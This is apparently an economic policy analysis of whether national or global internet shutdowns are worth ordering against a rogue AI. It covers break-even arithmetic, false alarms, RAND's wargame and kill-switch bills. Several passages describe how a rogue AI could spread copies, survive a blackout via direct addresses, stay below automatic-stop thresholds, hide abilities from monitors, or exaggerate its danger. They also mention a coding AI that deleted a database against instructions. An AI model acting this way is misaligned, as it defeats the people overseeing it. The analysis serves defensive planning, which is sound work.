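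A partial shutdown might be achievable. It could remove much of the internet's capacity and perhaps cut off some regions entirely, making it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if governments do this without preparing first, and lists finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of essential industries among the functions at risk. He doesn't put a figure on the harm, which would depend on which functions failed and for how long.

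The connections that survive a partial shutdown might help the AI more than they help people. Most people can't use the internet without its ordinary services, but Vermeer thinks a very capable AI might find ways to do so. If he is right, shops and hospitals could lose most of their service while the AI stayed partly connected. A partial shutdown could then cost nearly as much as a complete one but do much less to contain the AI.

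A global shutdown also wouldn't remove the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet. This is a strong reason to think the shutdown would last weeks rather than days, so the 30-day totals are more relevant than the one-day totals.

Vermeer also considers electromagnetic pulse weapons and judges them highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. They could badly damage power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake their use for an attack and retaliate. They also might not destroy enough computers to stop the AI. He points out that people might need their own computers and electricity to keep fighting it, so the damage could leave them worse off than the AI.

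The world rows of the table indicate only the rough scale of the possible damage, because a real attempt to disconnect the world would affect countries very unevenly. A 10% loss is probably too high an estimate for poor countries where fewer people work online. For rich countries, it may be too low after the first few days, because no undamaged economy would be left to supply spare parts, lend engineers or take over orders.

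## When could the shutdown cost as much as the attack?

A shutdown is worth ordering if, on average, it would prevent more damage than it causes. Four quantities decide whether it does:

- C is the self-inflicted cost of the shutdown.
- D is the avoidable damage, which the attack would still do if nobody shut anything down.
- e is the effectiveness, the share of the avoidable damage that the shutdown prevents.
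- p is the probability, when officials give the order, that a dangerous rogue AI is really at work.

If the alarm is real, the shutdown prevents e × D of damage. If it is false, it prevents nothing. The average is p × e × D, so the shutdown pays when:

> p × e × D > C

Suppose a shutdown would cost $150 billion, about what the United States would lose in 17 days offline if GDP fell by 10% during that time. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, and they expect the shutdown to prevent half of the damage from a real attack. For the shutdown to be worth its cost, the damage from an attack without a shutdown would have to exceed $150 billion ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or $1.5 trillion, which is ten times the cost of the shutdown.

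Doubling p or e halves this threshold, and so does halving C. Some of these inputs are much more uncertain than others. The next table changes one input at a time. The range for C uses the low and high shares of GDP from the earlier estimates (3.5% and 40%), and the ranges for e and p are guesses.

| Input | Range | Damage needed to break even | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $53 billion to $610 billion | $530 billion to $6.1 trillion | 11 |
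| e | 0.9 to 0.1 | $830 billion to $7.5 trillion | 9 |
| p | 0.9 to 0.01 | $330 billion to $30 trillion | 90 |

Of these three, the probability of a real alarm matters most. D is even less certain, since published scenarios range from a few billion dollars to hundreds of trillions.

The rule uses a single value for C, although a shutdown costs more after a false alarm than during a real attack. If the same shutdown cost $90 billion during a real attack and $150 billion after a false alarm, its expected cost at p = 0.2 would be $138 billion. The correction from $150 billion is small because four in five such alarms are false.

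### Comparing a measure with the next narrower one

Passing the break-even test isn't enough to justify a blackout, because officials can usually do something cheaper. Suppose D is $2 trillion and p is 0.2. The cost of closing a cloud region comes from the 2025 AWS outage, and the other figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Expected damage prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
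| Close one cloud region for three days | $3 billion | 20% | $80 billion | $77 billion |
| Isolate the country | $50 billion | 40% | $160 billion | $110 billion |
| Black out the internet | $150 billion | 50% | $200 billion | $50 billion |

Considered alone, the blackout passes the test, because it prevents $200 billion in damage and costs $150 billion. But going from isolation to a blackout costs another $100 billion and prevents only another $40 billion in damage. Officials should stop at isolation unless D is above $5 trillion. In general, the wider measure is worth choosing only if p × D × the extra effectiveness exceeds the extra cost.

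Vermeer makes a similar argument about electromagnetic pulse weapons. If authorities can identify specific targets, he thinks they would probably do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centres or a region. Some useful measures don't switch anything off, such as the publicity campaigns Barnett and colleagues mention, which urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. In the example above, a campaign that prevented 1% of the damage would be worth $4 billion.

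But if officials start with the narrowest measure, closing one region, and the AI spreads while they wait to see whether that works, a later blackout will prevent less than half of the damage.

### NotPetya and smaller attacks

The malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to more than 60 other countries in June 2017. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, according to a Wired article quoted by Xanni (2018). Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, could trace only about $4.9 billion to known victims. He assumes that companies that published no figure lost little, so the true total could be anywhere between the two estimates.

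At the middle estimate, the United States would lose $10 billion, the amount of damage NotPetya caused, in about 27 hours offline. A longer shutdown would have cost more than it saved, even if officials had been certain of the threat and the shutdown had prevented all of that damage.

A narrower measure, cutting Ukraine's foreign links before the malware got out, could have prevented most of the loss fairly cheaply. Johansmeyer attributes at most $560 million of the loss to Ukraine, and the most expensive victims were multinational companies such as the drugmaker Merck and the shipping line Maersk. The security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but it was probably counting infected computers. Ukraine would have had to cut the links before anyone knew how expensive the attack would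 become.

Smaller attacks can still count as national emergencies. In 2011 the US government set the threshold for a cyberattack on data to become a national-level event at $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. An American blackout would cost that much in less than four hours, so a longer one would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all the losses from such an attack.

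### The Playbook's multi-trillion-dollar scenarios

No AI has caused a larger disaster, so estimates of D have to come from scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the research organisation Apollo Research, and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

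The table shows seven of their estimates. The last column, calculated from them, gives the longest worldwide internet blackout that would break even, assuming p is 0.2, e is 0.5 and the world loses $35 billion a day.

| Scenario | Damage | Derivation | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario mentions "billions" | 12 minutes |
| Blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months, at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour | 6 days |
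| US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | Average of two estimates for a war over Taiwan, 1% and 10% of world GDP | 16 days |
| Paralysed American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | 38 days |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | Average of two estimates of Covid's cost | 41 days |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death | 342 days |
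| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and an estimate based on $50,000 per life | 4.2 years |

The break-even lengths in the last two rows assume a constant daily cost. The daily cost wouldn't stay constant for a year, because firms would go bankrupt and people would die.

The infrastructure estimate is the most relevant to a network shutdown, but it is weak. In its scenario, a security AI locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks across the United States. Stix and colleagues compare this to Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual GDP, and to Hurricane Sandy. If each hurricane had hit the whole country as hard as the area it struck, Maria would have done $25.4 trillion in damage and Sandy $1.28 trillion. The estimate is the average of the two, $13.3 trillion.

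But hurricanes destroy houses and power lines, most of which would survive a software attack. The average also combines estimates that differ 20-fold, enough to change whether the shutdown is worthwhile. At $1.28 trillion, the $150 billion shutdown in the first example would prevent only $128 billion of damage and wouldn't be worth it. At $25.4 trillion, it would prevent damage worth almost 17 times its cost.

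The electricity estimate is better because it multiplies a quantity by a price. (The lower bound appears as "$0.82 billion", but the inputs give $0.82 trillion.) The price is based on outages of 8–16 hours, but over three months some customers would adapt and others would go out of business. The result is about 16% of what the American and EU economies produce in three months, which is plausible if they lose about 10% of their electricity.

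The damage estimates for both scenarios also include harm from people's efforts to fight the AI. In one, people pull computer systems offline as trust in AI collapses. In the other, they remove AI from critical infrastructure, which makes public services worse. A shutdown could add to this damage.

One of the 12 estimates, $16.7 trillion, is for the loss when people physically stop a network of automated companies, not for an attack. Even the best case in this scenario brings "decades of economic dislocation". Stix and colleagues assume a loss like that of the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by about 15%, and apply this percentage to world GDP in 2025. This loss is C in the terms used here, and it is larger than the damage in six of the other 11 scenarios. The scenario assumes an economy that relies on AI far more than today's does.

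The theft estimate has a different problem, because stolen money is transferred rather than destroyed. The extinction estimate mixes two methods that measure different things. One values each life at $50,000 and reaches $600 trillion, which implies 12 billion people, while the calculation for the deadlier pandemic uses 8 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, 200 times the $50,000 used here.

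Stix and colleagues' estimates are adequate for their purpose, which was to place the scenarios on a chart. The chart has a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, so doubling an estimate moves a scenario by only two points. In the break-even rule, however, doubling D doubles the benefit of the shutdown. The estimates also cover all the damage in a scenario, whereas D includes only the damage still to come when officials decide. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is.

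### False alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose officials review 10,000 suspicious incidents, ten of which involve a dangerous rogue AI. Their detector catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about ten real alarms and 100 false ones, so p, the chance that an alarm is real, is only 9%. A $150 billion shutdown that prevents half the damage then breaks even if the attack would otherwise cause $3.3 trillion in damage. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless incidents instead, p would be about 50% and the threshold would fall to $600 billion. Better detection could save more than any realistic cut in the cost of a blackout.

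The number of false alarms also depends on what officials count as loss of control. The EU's code of practice for AI companies includes cases where people can't reliably direct a model. Stix and colleagues argue that, under this definition, loss of control may already have happened. They mention a coding AI that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That incident was easy to contain, and a definition that covers both it and a global attack would be useless as a trigger for a blackout.

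Finding out who is behind an attack can be slow. Attribution emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack. Officials may have identified the attacker much earlier, but those deciding on a shutdown might need an answer within hours.

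An attacker could also fake an alarm to provoke a shutdown. A hostile state might imitate a rogue AI, or a real rogue AI might exaggerate its danger because a shutdown would hamper the people hunting it. If faking the alarm costs $10 million and triggers a $150 billion shutdown, each dollar the attacker spends causes $15,000 of damage.

States have some reason to hold back from ordinary cyberattacks, because the damage can spread to their own companies. Johansmeyer puts NotPetya's cost to Russia at perhaps $245 million, though he calls the estimate rough. This deterrent would be weaker if a state faked a rogue AI to provoke a shutdown, because the shutdown would mostly hurt the country that ordered it. A government would be easier to trick if it promised to disconnect automatically at a certain signal. It would be safer to require evidence that is hard to fake, such as copies of the AI recovered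 from several unrelated networks.

### Harm that a shutdown can't stop

A shutdown can also fail when the alarm is real and the attack is large. In several of the Playbook's scenarios, an AI helps to release a biological weapon. Once people are infected, cutting the internet doesn't stop the virus, and it makes it harder for hospitals and vaccine researchers to work together. The shutdown would help only if the AI was preparing further attacks that depended on the network. D would then cover only those attacks, not the deaths that were already unavoidable.

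The AI might also survive the shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that switching a system off works only if people find the danger in time, know where it is and can stop it without creating a greater hazard. If copies kept running on private networks, people would not know where the danger was, and a national power cut might create a greater hazard than the AI.

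Vermeer says electromagnetic pulse weapons must harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than they harm people's ability to respond, or using them would be worse than the problem they are meant to solve. The same condition applies to widespread shutdowns, and he describes a similar trade-off for shutting down the internet.

His analysis of the domain name system shows how a shutdown might fail this condition. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, and ordinary users would lose access to websites. A capable AI, however, might use the numerical addresses directly or a stored copy of the records.

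Such a measure can have a negative e in the break-even rule. Suppose an attack does $100 billion of damage a day, and defenders with a working network need ten days to remove the AI, so D is $1 trillion. A blackout cuts the damage to $40 billion a day, but the defenders have to travel between sites and exchange files by hand.

| Days needed to remove the AI during the blackout | Total damage from the attack | Effectiveness |
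|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400 billion | 0.6 |
| 20 | $800 billion | 0.2 |
| 25 | $1 trillion | 0 |
| 30 | $1.2 trillion | –0.2 |

If removal takes more than 25 days, the blackout increases the damage from the attack, on top of its own cost. The extra damage grows with D, so with the same –0.2, the blackout would add $2 trillion to the damage from an attack ten times as large.

### Does a risk of extinction justify almost any cost?

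If a rogue AI might kill everyone, almost any shutdown looks cheap. With the Playbook's $543.5 trillion as D and an e of 0.5, a $150 billion shutdown breaks even when p is 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans alone would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so the break-even p could be lower still.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a related question. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and he asks what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. His baseline model works as follows:

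1. If nobody spends anything, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period.
2. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
3. People have to consume less to pay for it, and each further dollar they give up hurts more than the last.
4. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Future generations count for nothing.

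Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That is about twice the shutdown's $150 billion cost.

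The Covid pandemic is a precedent because the protective measure was a partial shutdown of the economy. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

We can also apply his value of life to an internet shutdown. A shutdown that cost $150 billion would cost about $440 per American, so it would be worth it if it lowered each American's risk of death by at least 1 in 23,000. Even a modest chance of preventing extinction can therefore justify a very expensive shutdown.

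It can't justify any cost whatsoever, even in Jones's own model. Doubling the initial risk to 2% raises the best spending only to 23.2% of GDP, because people who have already given up a lot of income need the rest more. And if the spending doesn't work well enough, the best amount is zero. An approximate test multiplies three numbers:

> effectiveness of a year's GDP × length of the period × value of the lives that spending could save

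In the baseline, the third number is 60% of a year's GDP, so the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Spending makes sense as long as the result is above 1. If the same money removed only a fifth as much risk, the result would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing even though everyone's life would still be at stake.

A shutdown that might not work is harder to justify than research that might not work. In Jones's model, money spent on research can at worst achieve nothing, whereas a shutdown can cripple the defenders or kill people by cutting off hospitals. If e is zero or negative, even an infinite D can't justify a shutdown.

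The cost of false alarms would also add up. A government that ordered the $150 billion shutdown at every alarm with a 1-in-1,800 chance of being real would pay, on average, about $270 trillion for each real one, or eight years of American GDP. This is acceptable under the break-even rule because every dollar counts equally, but a country would run out of money and public patience long before spending that much. Frequent shutdowns would also become less effective, because firms and households would install private links to get round them.

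In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those figures are opinions about AI in general, so an official can't use them as p, which depends on whether a particular alarm is real and how the attack would end.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that severe disruption wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, since people live in many places and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing arguments that AI systems could be hard to shut down need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they support fears of extinction. If he is right, extinction is less likely, and a narrower measure is more likely to be enough.

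Suppose there is a 20% chance that an alarm is real, and one in 1,000 real attacks would otherwise end in extinction. With the Playbook's figure for D and an e of 0.5, the shutdown's chance of preventing extinction is worth $54 billion, about a third of what the shutdown costs. If D is instead $3,400 trillion, the value of American lives, that chance is worth $340 billion, which is more than the shutdown costs. The decision therefore depends on ethical judgements about the value of life as well as on the evidence about the AI.

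### When to wait for better evidence

If officials wait, they may discover that the alarm is false and avoid the shutdown altogether. But if it is real, the AI does more damage in the meantime and becomes harder to stop. Suppose they could learn the truth within a day. Waiting is then better than acting at once if:

> (1 – p) × C > p × (loss of effectiveness) × D

The left side is the average saving from avoiding a false alarm, and the right side is the average damage from acting late. The table assumes that the shutdown costs $150 billion and that its effectiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.4 during the day.

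| p | D | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $10 trillion | $142.5 billion | $50 billion | Wait |
| 0.2 | $2 trillion | $120 billion | $40 billion | Wait |
| 0.2 | $10 trillion | $120 billion | $200 billion | Act now |
| 0.8 | $2 trillion | $30 billion | $160 billion | Act now |

Waiting is most valuable when the alarm is doubtful and the AI is spreading slowly. In the second row, waiting remains the better choice as long as effectiveness stays above 0.2. An AI that doubled its number of copies every hour could push effectiveness below 0.2 well before the day was over.

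Waiting can be better than acting at once even if the evidence is imperfect. Suppose the extra day's investigation confirms 90% of real attacks but also wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. In the second row, waiting would then have an expected net benefit of $105 billion, compared with $130 billion for waiting with perfect evidence and $50 billion for acting at once.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a similar choice about when to hold a planned pause in AI development. Researchers may learn more from a short pause if they postpone it, but in the model the danger rises while they wait, and a later pause can't reduce the risks already run. An emergency leaves much less time to learn.

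A narrow measure can make waiting safer. In the second row, suppose that while officials investigate, they close the cloud region where they found the AI, at a cost of $1 billion for the day. If this stops the AI from spreading, effectiveness stays at 0.5 and the expected net benefit rises from $130 billion to $169 billion. If the AI has already left the region, they are $1 billion worse off than if they had simply waited.

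## Would the cost delay the order, and how can it be reduced?

A shutdown immediately imposes costs on people who will complain about them, while the damage it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway. Officials therefore have a reason to delay the order, even when they would learn nothing by waiting.

In the earlier example, a blackout costs $150 billion, there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, and the attack would do another $2 trillion of damage. If officials act at once, the blackout prevents half of that damage, so its expected benefit is $200 billion. If its effectiveness then falls by one percentage point an hour, each hour of delay reduces the expected benefit by $4 billion. Officials may find that loss acceptable for one more meeting. But after 13 hours the expected benefit is down to $148 billion, which is less than the blackout costs, so the delay has made it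 not worth ordering.

Fear of blame also encourages delay. Four out of five such alarms are false, and after a false one everyone knows who ordered the needless shutdown. If the alarm is real and the shutdown works, no disaster happens, so the order may still look like an overreaction.

### Do people in charge really hesitate?

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, argues that they do. Switching off an AI would hurt its developer's staff, shareholders and customers in particular, while the benefit, a smaller chance of some unknown disaster, would be spread over everyone. The essay supports this with several cases:

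- NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died.
- The mayor of New Orleans ordered people to leave only the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived. More than 70,000 couldn't get out, and hundreds died.
- NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a hurricane approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the forecast was clear, it was too late to move it.
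- OpenAI's board took Altman back under pressure. Senior employees had been about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion.

A reader's comment under the essay disputes the last case. The commenter argues that the board had support at first and lost it when people realised it had no good reason for the dismissal. If so, officials who order a shutdown will need evidence they can show the public, and a lower cost won't be enough to keep the order in force.

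These cases can't be used to estimate how often people hesitate, because they were chosen for their bad decisions. The essay leaves out the evacuations and postponed launches that turned out to be unnecessary. There are also many examples of people acting quickly. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's order, and the Co-op cut off part of its own network before it was sure of the danger. Governments have also ordered many internet shutdowns, some just to stop cheating in exams. The officials who ordered them bore little of the cost themselves, which may matter more than the size of the total.

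### What RAND's players did

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise is a more direct test, although nobody's money was at stake. RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months from spring 2025 and published the results in October. In total, 50 participants (17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts) played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, in two-hour sessions.

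1. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it.
2. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

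In the first turn, the players did not know whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces near Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

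RAND doesn't report that cost delayed any decision. Players expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, and asked for estimates of them. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. This is weak evidence against the argument that cost would delay the order, because players in a two-hour game don't have to face angry hospital directors or risk losing an election.

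Not knowing what to switch off seems to have been a bigger obstacle. All four groups doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure first, but had little guidance beyond the government's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

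### Who could order a stop, and who would pay?

A company can suspend its own models, and the Fable 5 order showed that the American government can make it do so. Three proposals from 2026 would go further or might lead to new rules. Their status in December is uncertain. At last report, a House bill had been introduced in July, an attempt to fast-track a Senate bill had failed in September, and recommendations in California were due in November.

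The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that sell access to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if they earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. The companies would have to be able to block users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down completely.

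The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
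- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires that someone has already been harmed, so officials could often act early. But incidents during structured testing don't count. The break-in at Hugging Face, which supporters cite as a reason for the bill, began in a test, so it might not have qualified.

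A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is more than Anthropic could have lost in daily revenue from the Fable 5 suspension, but only about 11% of its total daily revenue in the third quarter. A company told to switch off everything might find it cheaper to pay the fine, although the government could also sue to enforce the order.

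The draft does not provide compensation for the company or its customers, or protect a company that obeys the order from lawsuits. Customers would get a warning where practicable, but no right of appeal. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions concerns about how businesses would keep operating. Since the suppliers' contracts may also exclude liability, customers would probably bear most of the loss.

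An example shows why it matters who pays. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer $50 million and its customers $100 million. There is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, in which case the suspension prevents $2 billion of damage to other people. The expected benefit of $200 million exceeds the total cost of $150 million, so the suspension is worthwhile.

Liability makes developers suspend a model sooner, but sometimes too soon. If the developer had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, suspending the model would save it $20 million on average and cost it $50 million, so it would keep the model running. If it were liable for all the damage, it would suspend the model. But it would also do so if the chance that the alarm was real were only 4%, because it would save $80 million on average, more than its own $50 million cost, and ignore its customers' $100 million loss.

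Government compensation would move the loss to taxpayers without reducing the total. Companies and their customers would then have less reason to resist a shutdown order, but the treasury would have more reason to delay it.

The Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would leave the decision to use it to the company, which has the most to lose from doing so. Second Thoughts would give that decision to an independent body, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failing rocket. On 16 September Kennedy asked to advance the bill by unanimous consent and Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

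California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that asks for recommendations by 16 November on whether state law should require a kill switch for AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to fully shut them down. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature. They will also cover which loss-of-control incidents companies have to report. Five days after the order, the state named experts to help carry it out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The press accounts don't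 mention what would trigger a shutdown or who would pay for it, though the recommendations might.

### Could a kill switch do more harm than good?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the House bill's powers, or create new problems with them, than to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Paul objects that a broad duty could apply to search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions.

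The House bill's thresholds partly address Paul's objection because they would exempt most small developers, but they wouldn't help a clinic whose prescription software uses one of the covered models.

Supporters say a clear process is better than improvising. One, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers who can stop their AI agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. The supporter gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for buyers such as banks, which may not want an agent they can't stop.

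The Fable 5 episode supports both sides. The government forced a costly suspension that, by Anthropic's account, achieved little, which is what Thierer fears. But it did so without this bill and without explaining its concern in detail. The bill would at least require a report to Congress on the reasons for each order and a response proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It wouldn't require the secretary to weigh the cost to customers before giving an emergency order, though the department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules.

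Hackers could also attack the switch. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so someone who broke into the department couldn't simply turn off a model, but they might still forge an order. In two of the RAND sessions, players raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many connected products. Some suggested building the switches physically into the machines. If such a switch works only by hand, hackers can't use it remotely, but the government would have to send someone to every machine.

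### Switching off less

Most ways to make a shutdown cheaper reduce C, the self-inflicted cost, but several also change the other terms of the break-even rule.

| Measure | Main effect | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips apart from ordinary cloud servers | Lowers C | Less sharing of spare capacity |
| Isolate smaller parts of a network | Lowers C | Lowers e if a copy is outside the isolated part |
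| Prepare offline payments and hospital procedures | Lowers C, and sometimes D | Bad payments and clerical errors |
| Rehearse the restart | Lowers C | Drills interrupt normal work |
| Install automatic stops that reset quickly | Raises e and lowers C | More false alarms, which lower p |
| Agree on joint action with other countries | Raises e, and p if countries share evidence | Partners may not act when the time comes |

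Housing AI chips separately from other servers would let a shutdown spare customers who have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose closing a large cloud region costs $1 billion a day, and closing only its AI buildings costs $200 million a day. Separation would then save $2.4 billion over a three-day closure. If there is a 1% chance of such a closure each year, separation is worth up to $24 million a year. That wouldn't pay for many new buildings, so it probably makes more sense to plan separation into new sites than to rebuild old ones. The AI buildings would also need their own login and address services, or closing them could still disrupt the rest of the region.

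Isolating smaller parts of a network can be cheaper because it may only require changes to software and settings. The House bill lists measures short of a shutdown, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version. A company may also be able to limit the network cuts in the August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to one group of agents instead of disconnecting the whole office. Because the Co-op's network was divided, its shops could keep taking card payments while staff rebuilt another part of it.

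Officials can isolate small parts of the network only if they know what is connected and where. RAND's players wanted to know which connected machines are in use in the United States, and how to work with the companies that make and run them. Many of these machines are made abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to take part.

### Working offline

The shop in the earlier example loses $700 of card sales a day in a blackout. If its card terminal can store payments and send them later, and $560 of the sales go through this way, the loss falls to $140. If 2% of the stored payments then fail, the shop loses about another $11. Banks can limit these losses by setting a maximum for each offline payment.

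The same terminal would also help if the attack, rather than the government, cut the connection. It would then reduce D as well as C, making the shutdown cheaper but also less necessary.

Hospitals can prepare by keeping paper forms, printed medication lists and a telephone line that doesn't depend on the internet. Ireland's hospitals went back to paper in 2021 and still had to cancel many appointments, so these preparations probably protect urgent patients better than they protect routine work. In the earlier estimate for the United States, 900 deaths would double the cost of a day offline. If preparation prevented a third of those deaths, it would save $3 billion a day.

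All four RAND groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher prioritises food supply, medicines and spare capacity in the power system. These priorities make sense for a long shutdown, when shortages could cost more than missed card payments.

### Stopping and restarting faster

In the earlier example of a two-day shutdown, faster recovery cut the total cost from $950 million to $530 million, a saving of $420 million. Yearly drills that cost $20 million and achieved this saving would pay for themselves if the chance of a shutdown were above about 5% a year. That threshold would be lower if the drills also helped with ordinary outages, such as the AWS failure of 2025.

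Drills should also test whether a system stays off. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its release in 2016, after users taught it to write offensive messages. A week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing. Engineers will also need a way to talk to each other. Players in one RAND session pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so the response would need a separate, trusted channel.

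Automatic stops can act before a committee can meet. Gruetzemacher compares them to the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast and to emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. They suit accidental losses of control, where breaking a connection may be enough. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

A quick restart makes false alarms more tolerable. Suppose a shutdown prevents $50 million of damage when the alarm is real. If the shutdown lasts ten minutes and costs $1 million, it is worthwhile when at least 2% of alarms are real. If restarting takes all day and the shutdown costs $20 million, at least 40% must be real.

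Automatic stops are less suitable against an AI that resists. It could learn the threshold that triggers them and stay just below it, or set them off repeatedly until somebody disables them. For this kind of incident, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that people deliberately authorise and escalate.

### Acting with other countries

A country that disconnects alone may bear the full cost and still leave copies of the AI running abroad. Suppose two countries face the same AI. The alarm has a 20% chance of being real, and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, split equally between them. A shutdown would cost each country that orders one $50 billion. One shutdown would prevent 20% of the damage, and two would prevent 80%. The table shows each country's expected gain or loss.

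| Who shuts down | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | –$30 billion | +$20 billion |
| Both | +$30 billion | +$30 billion |

Neither side wants to act alone, but each does better by joining once the other has acted. An agreement could therefore hold without penalties, as long as each side trusts the other to act. If the numbers were less favourable, B might prefer to let A act alone.

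Players in all four RAND sessions considered international cooperation, including with China, vital and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Such a channel could also help each side work out whether the other was behind the attack, the question that most divided the players' plans.

### Can a shutdown be too cheap?

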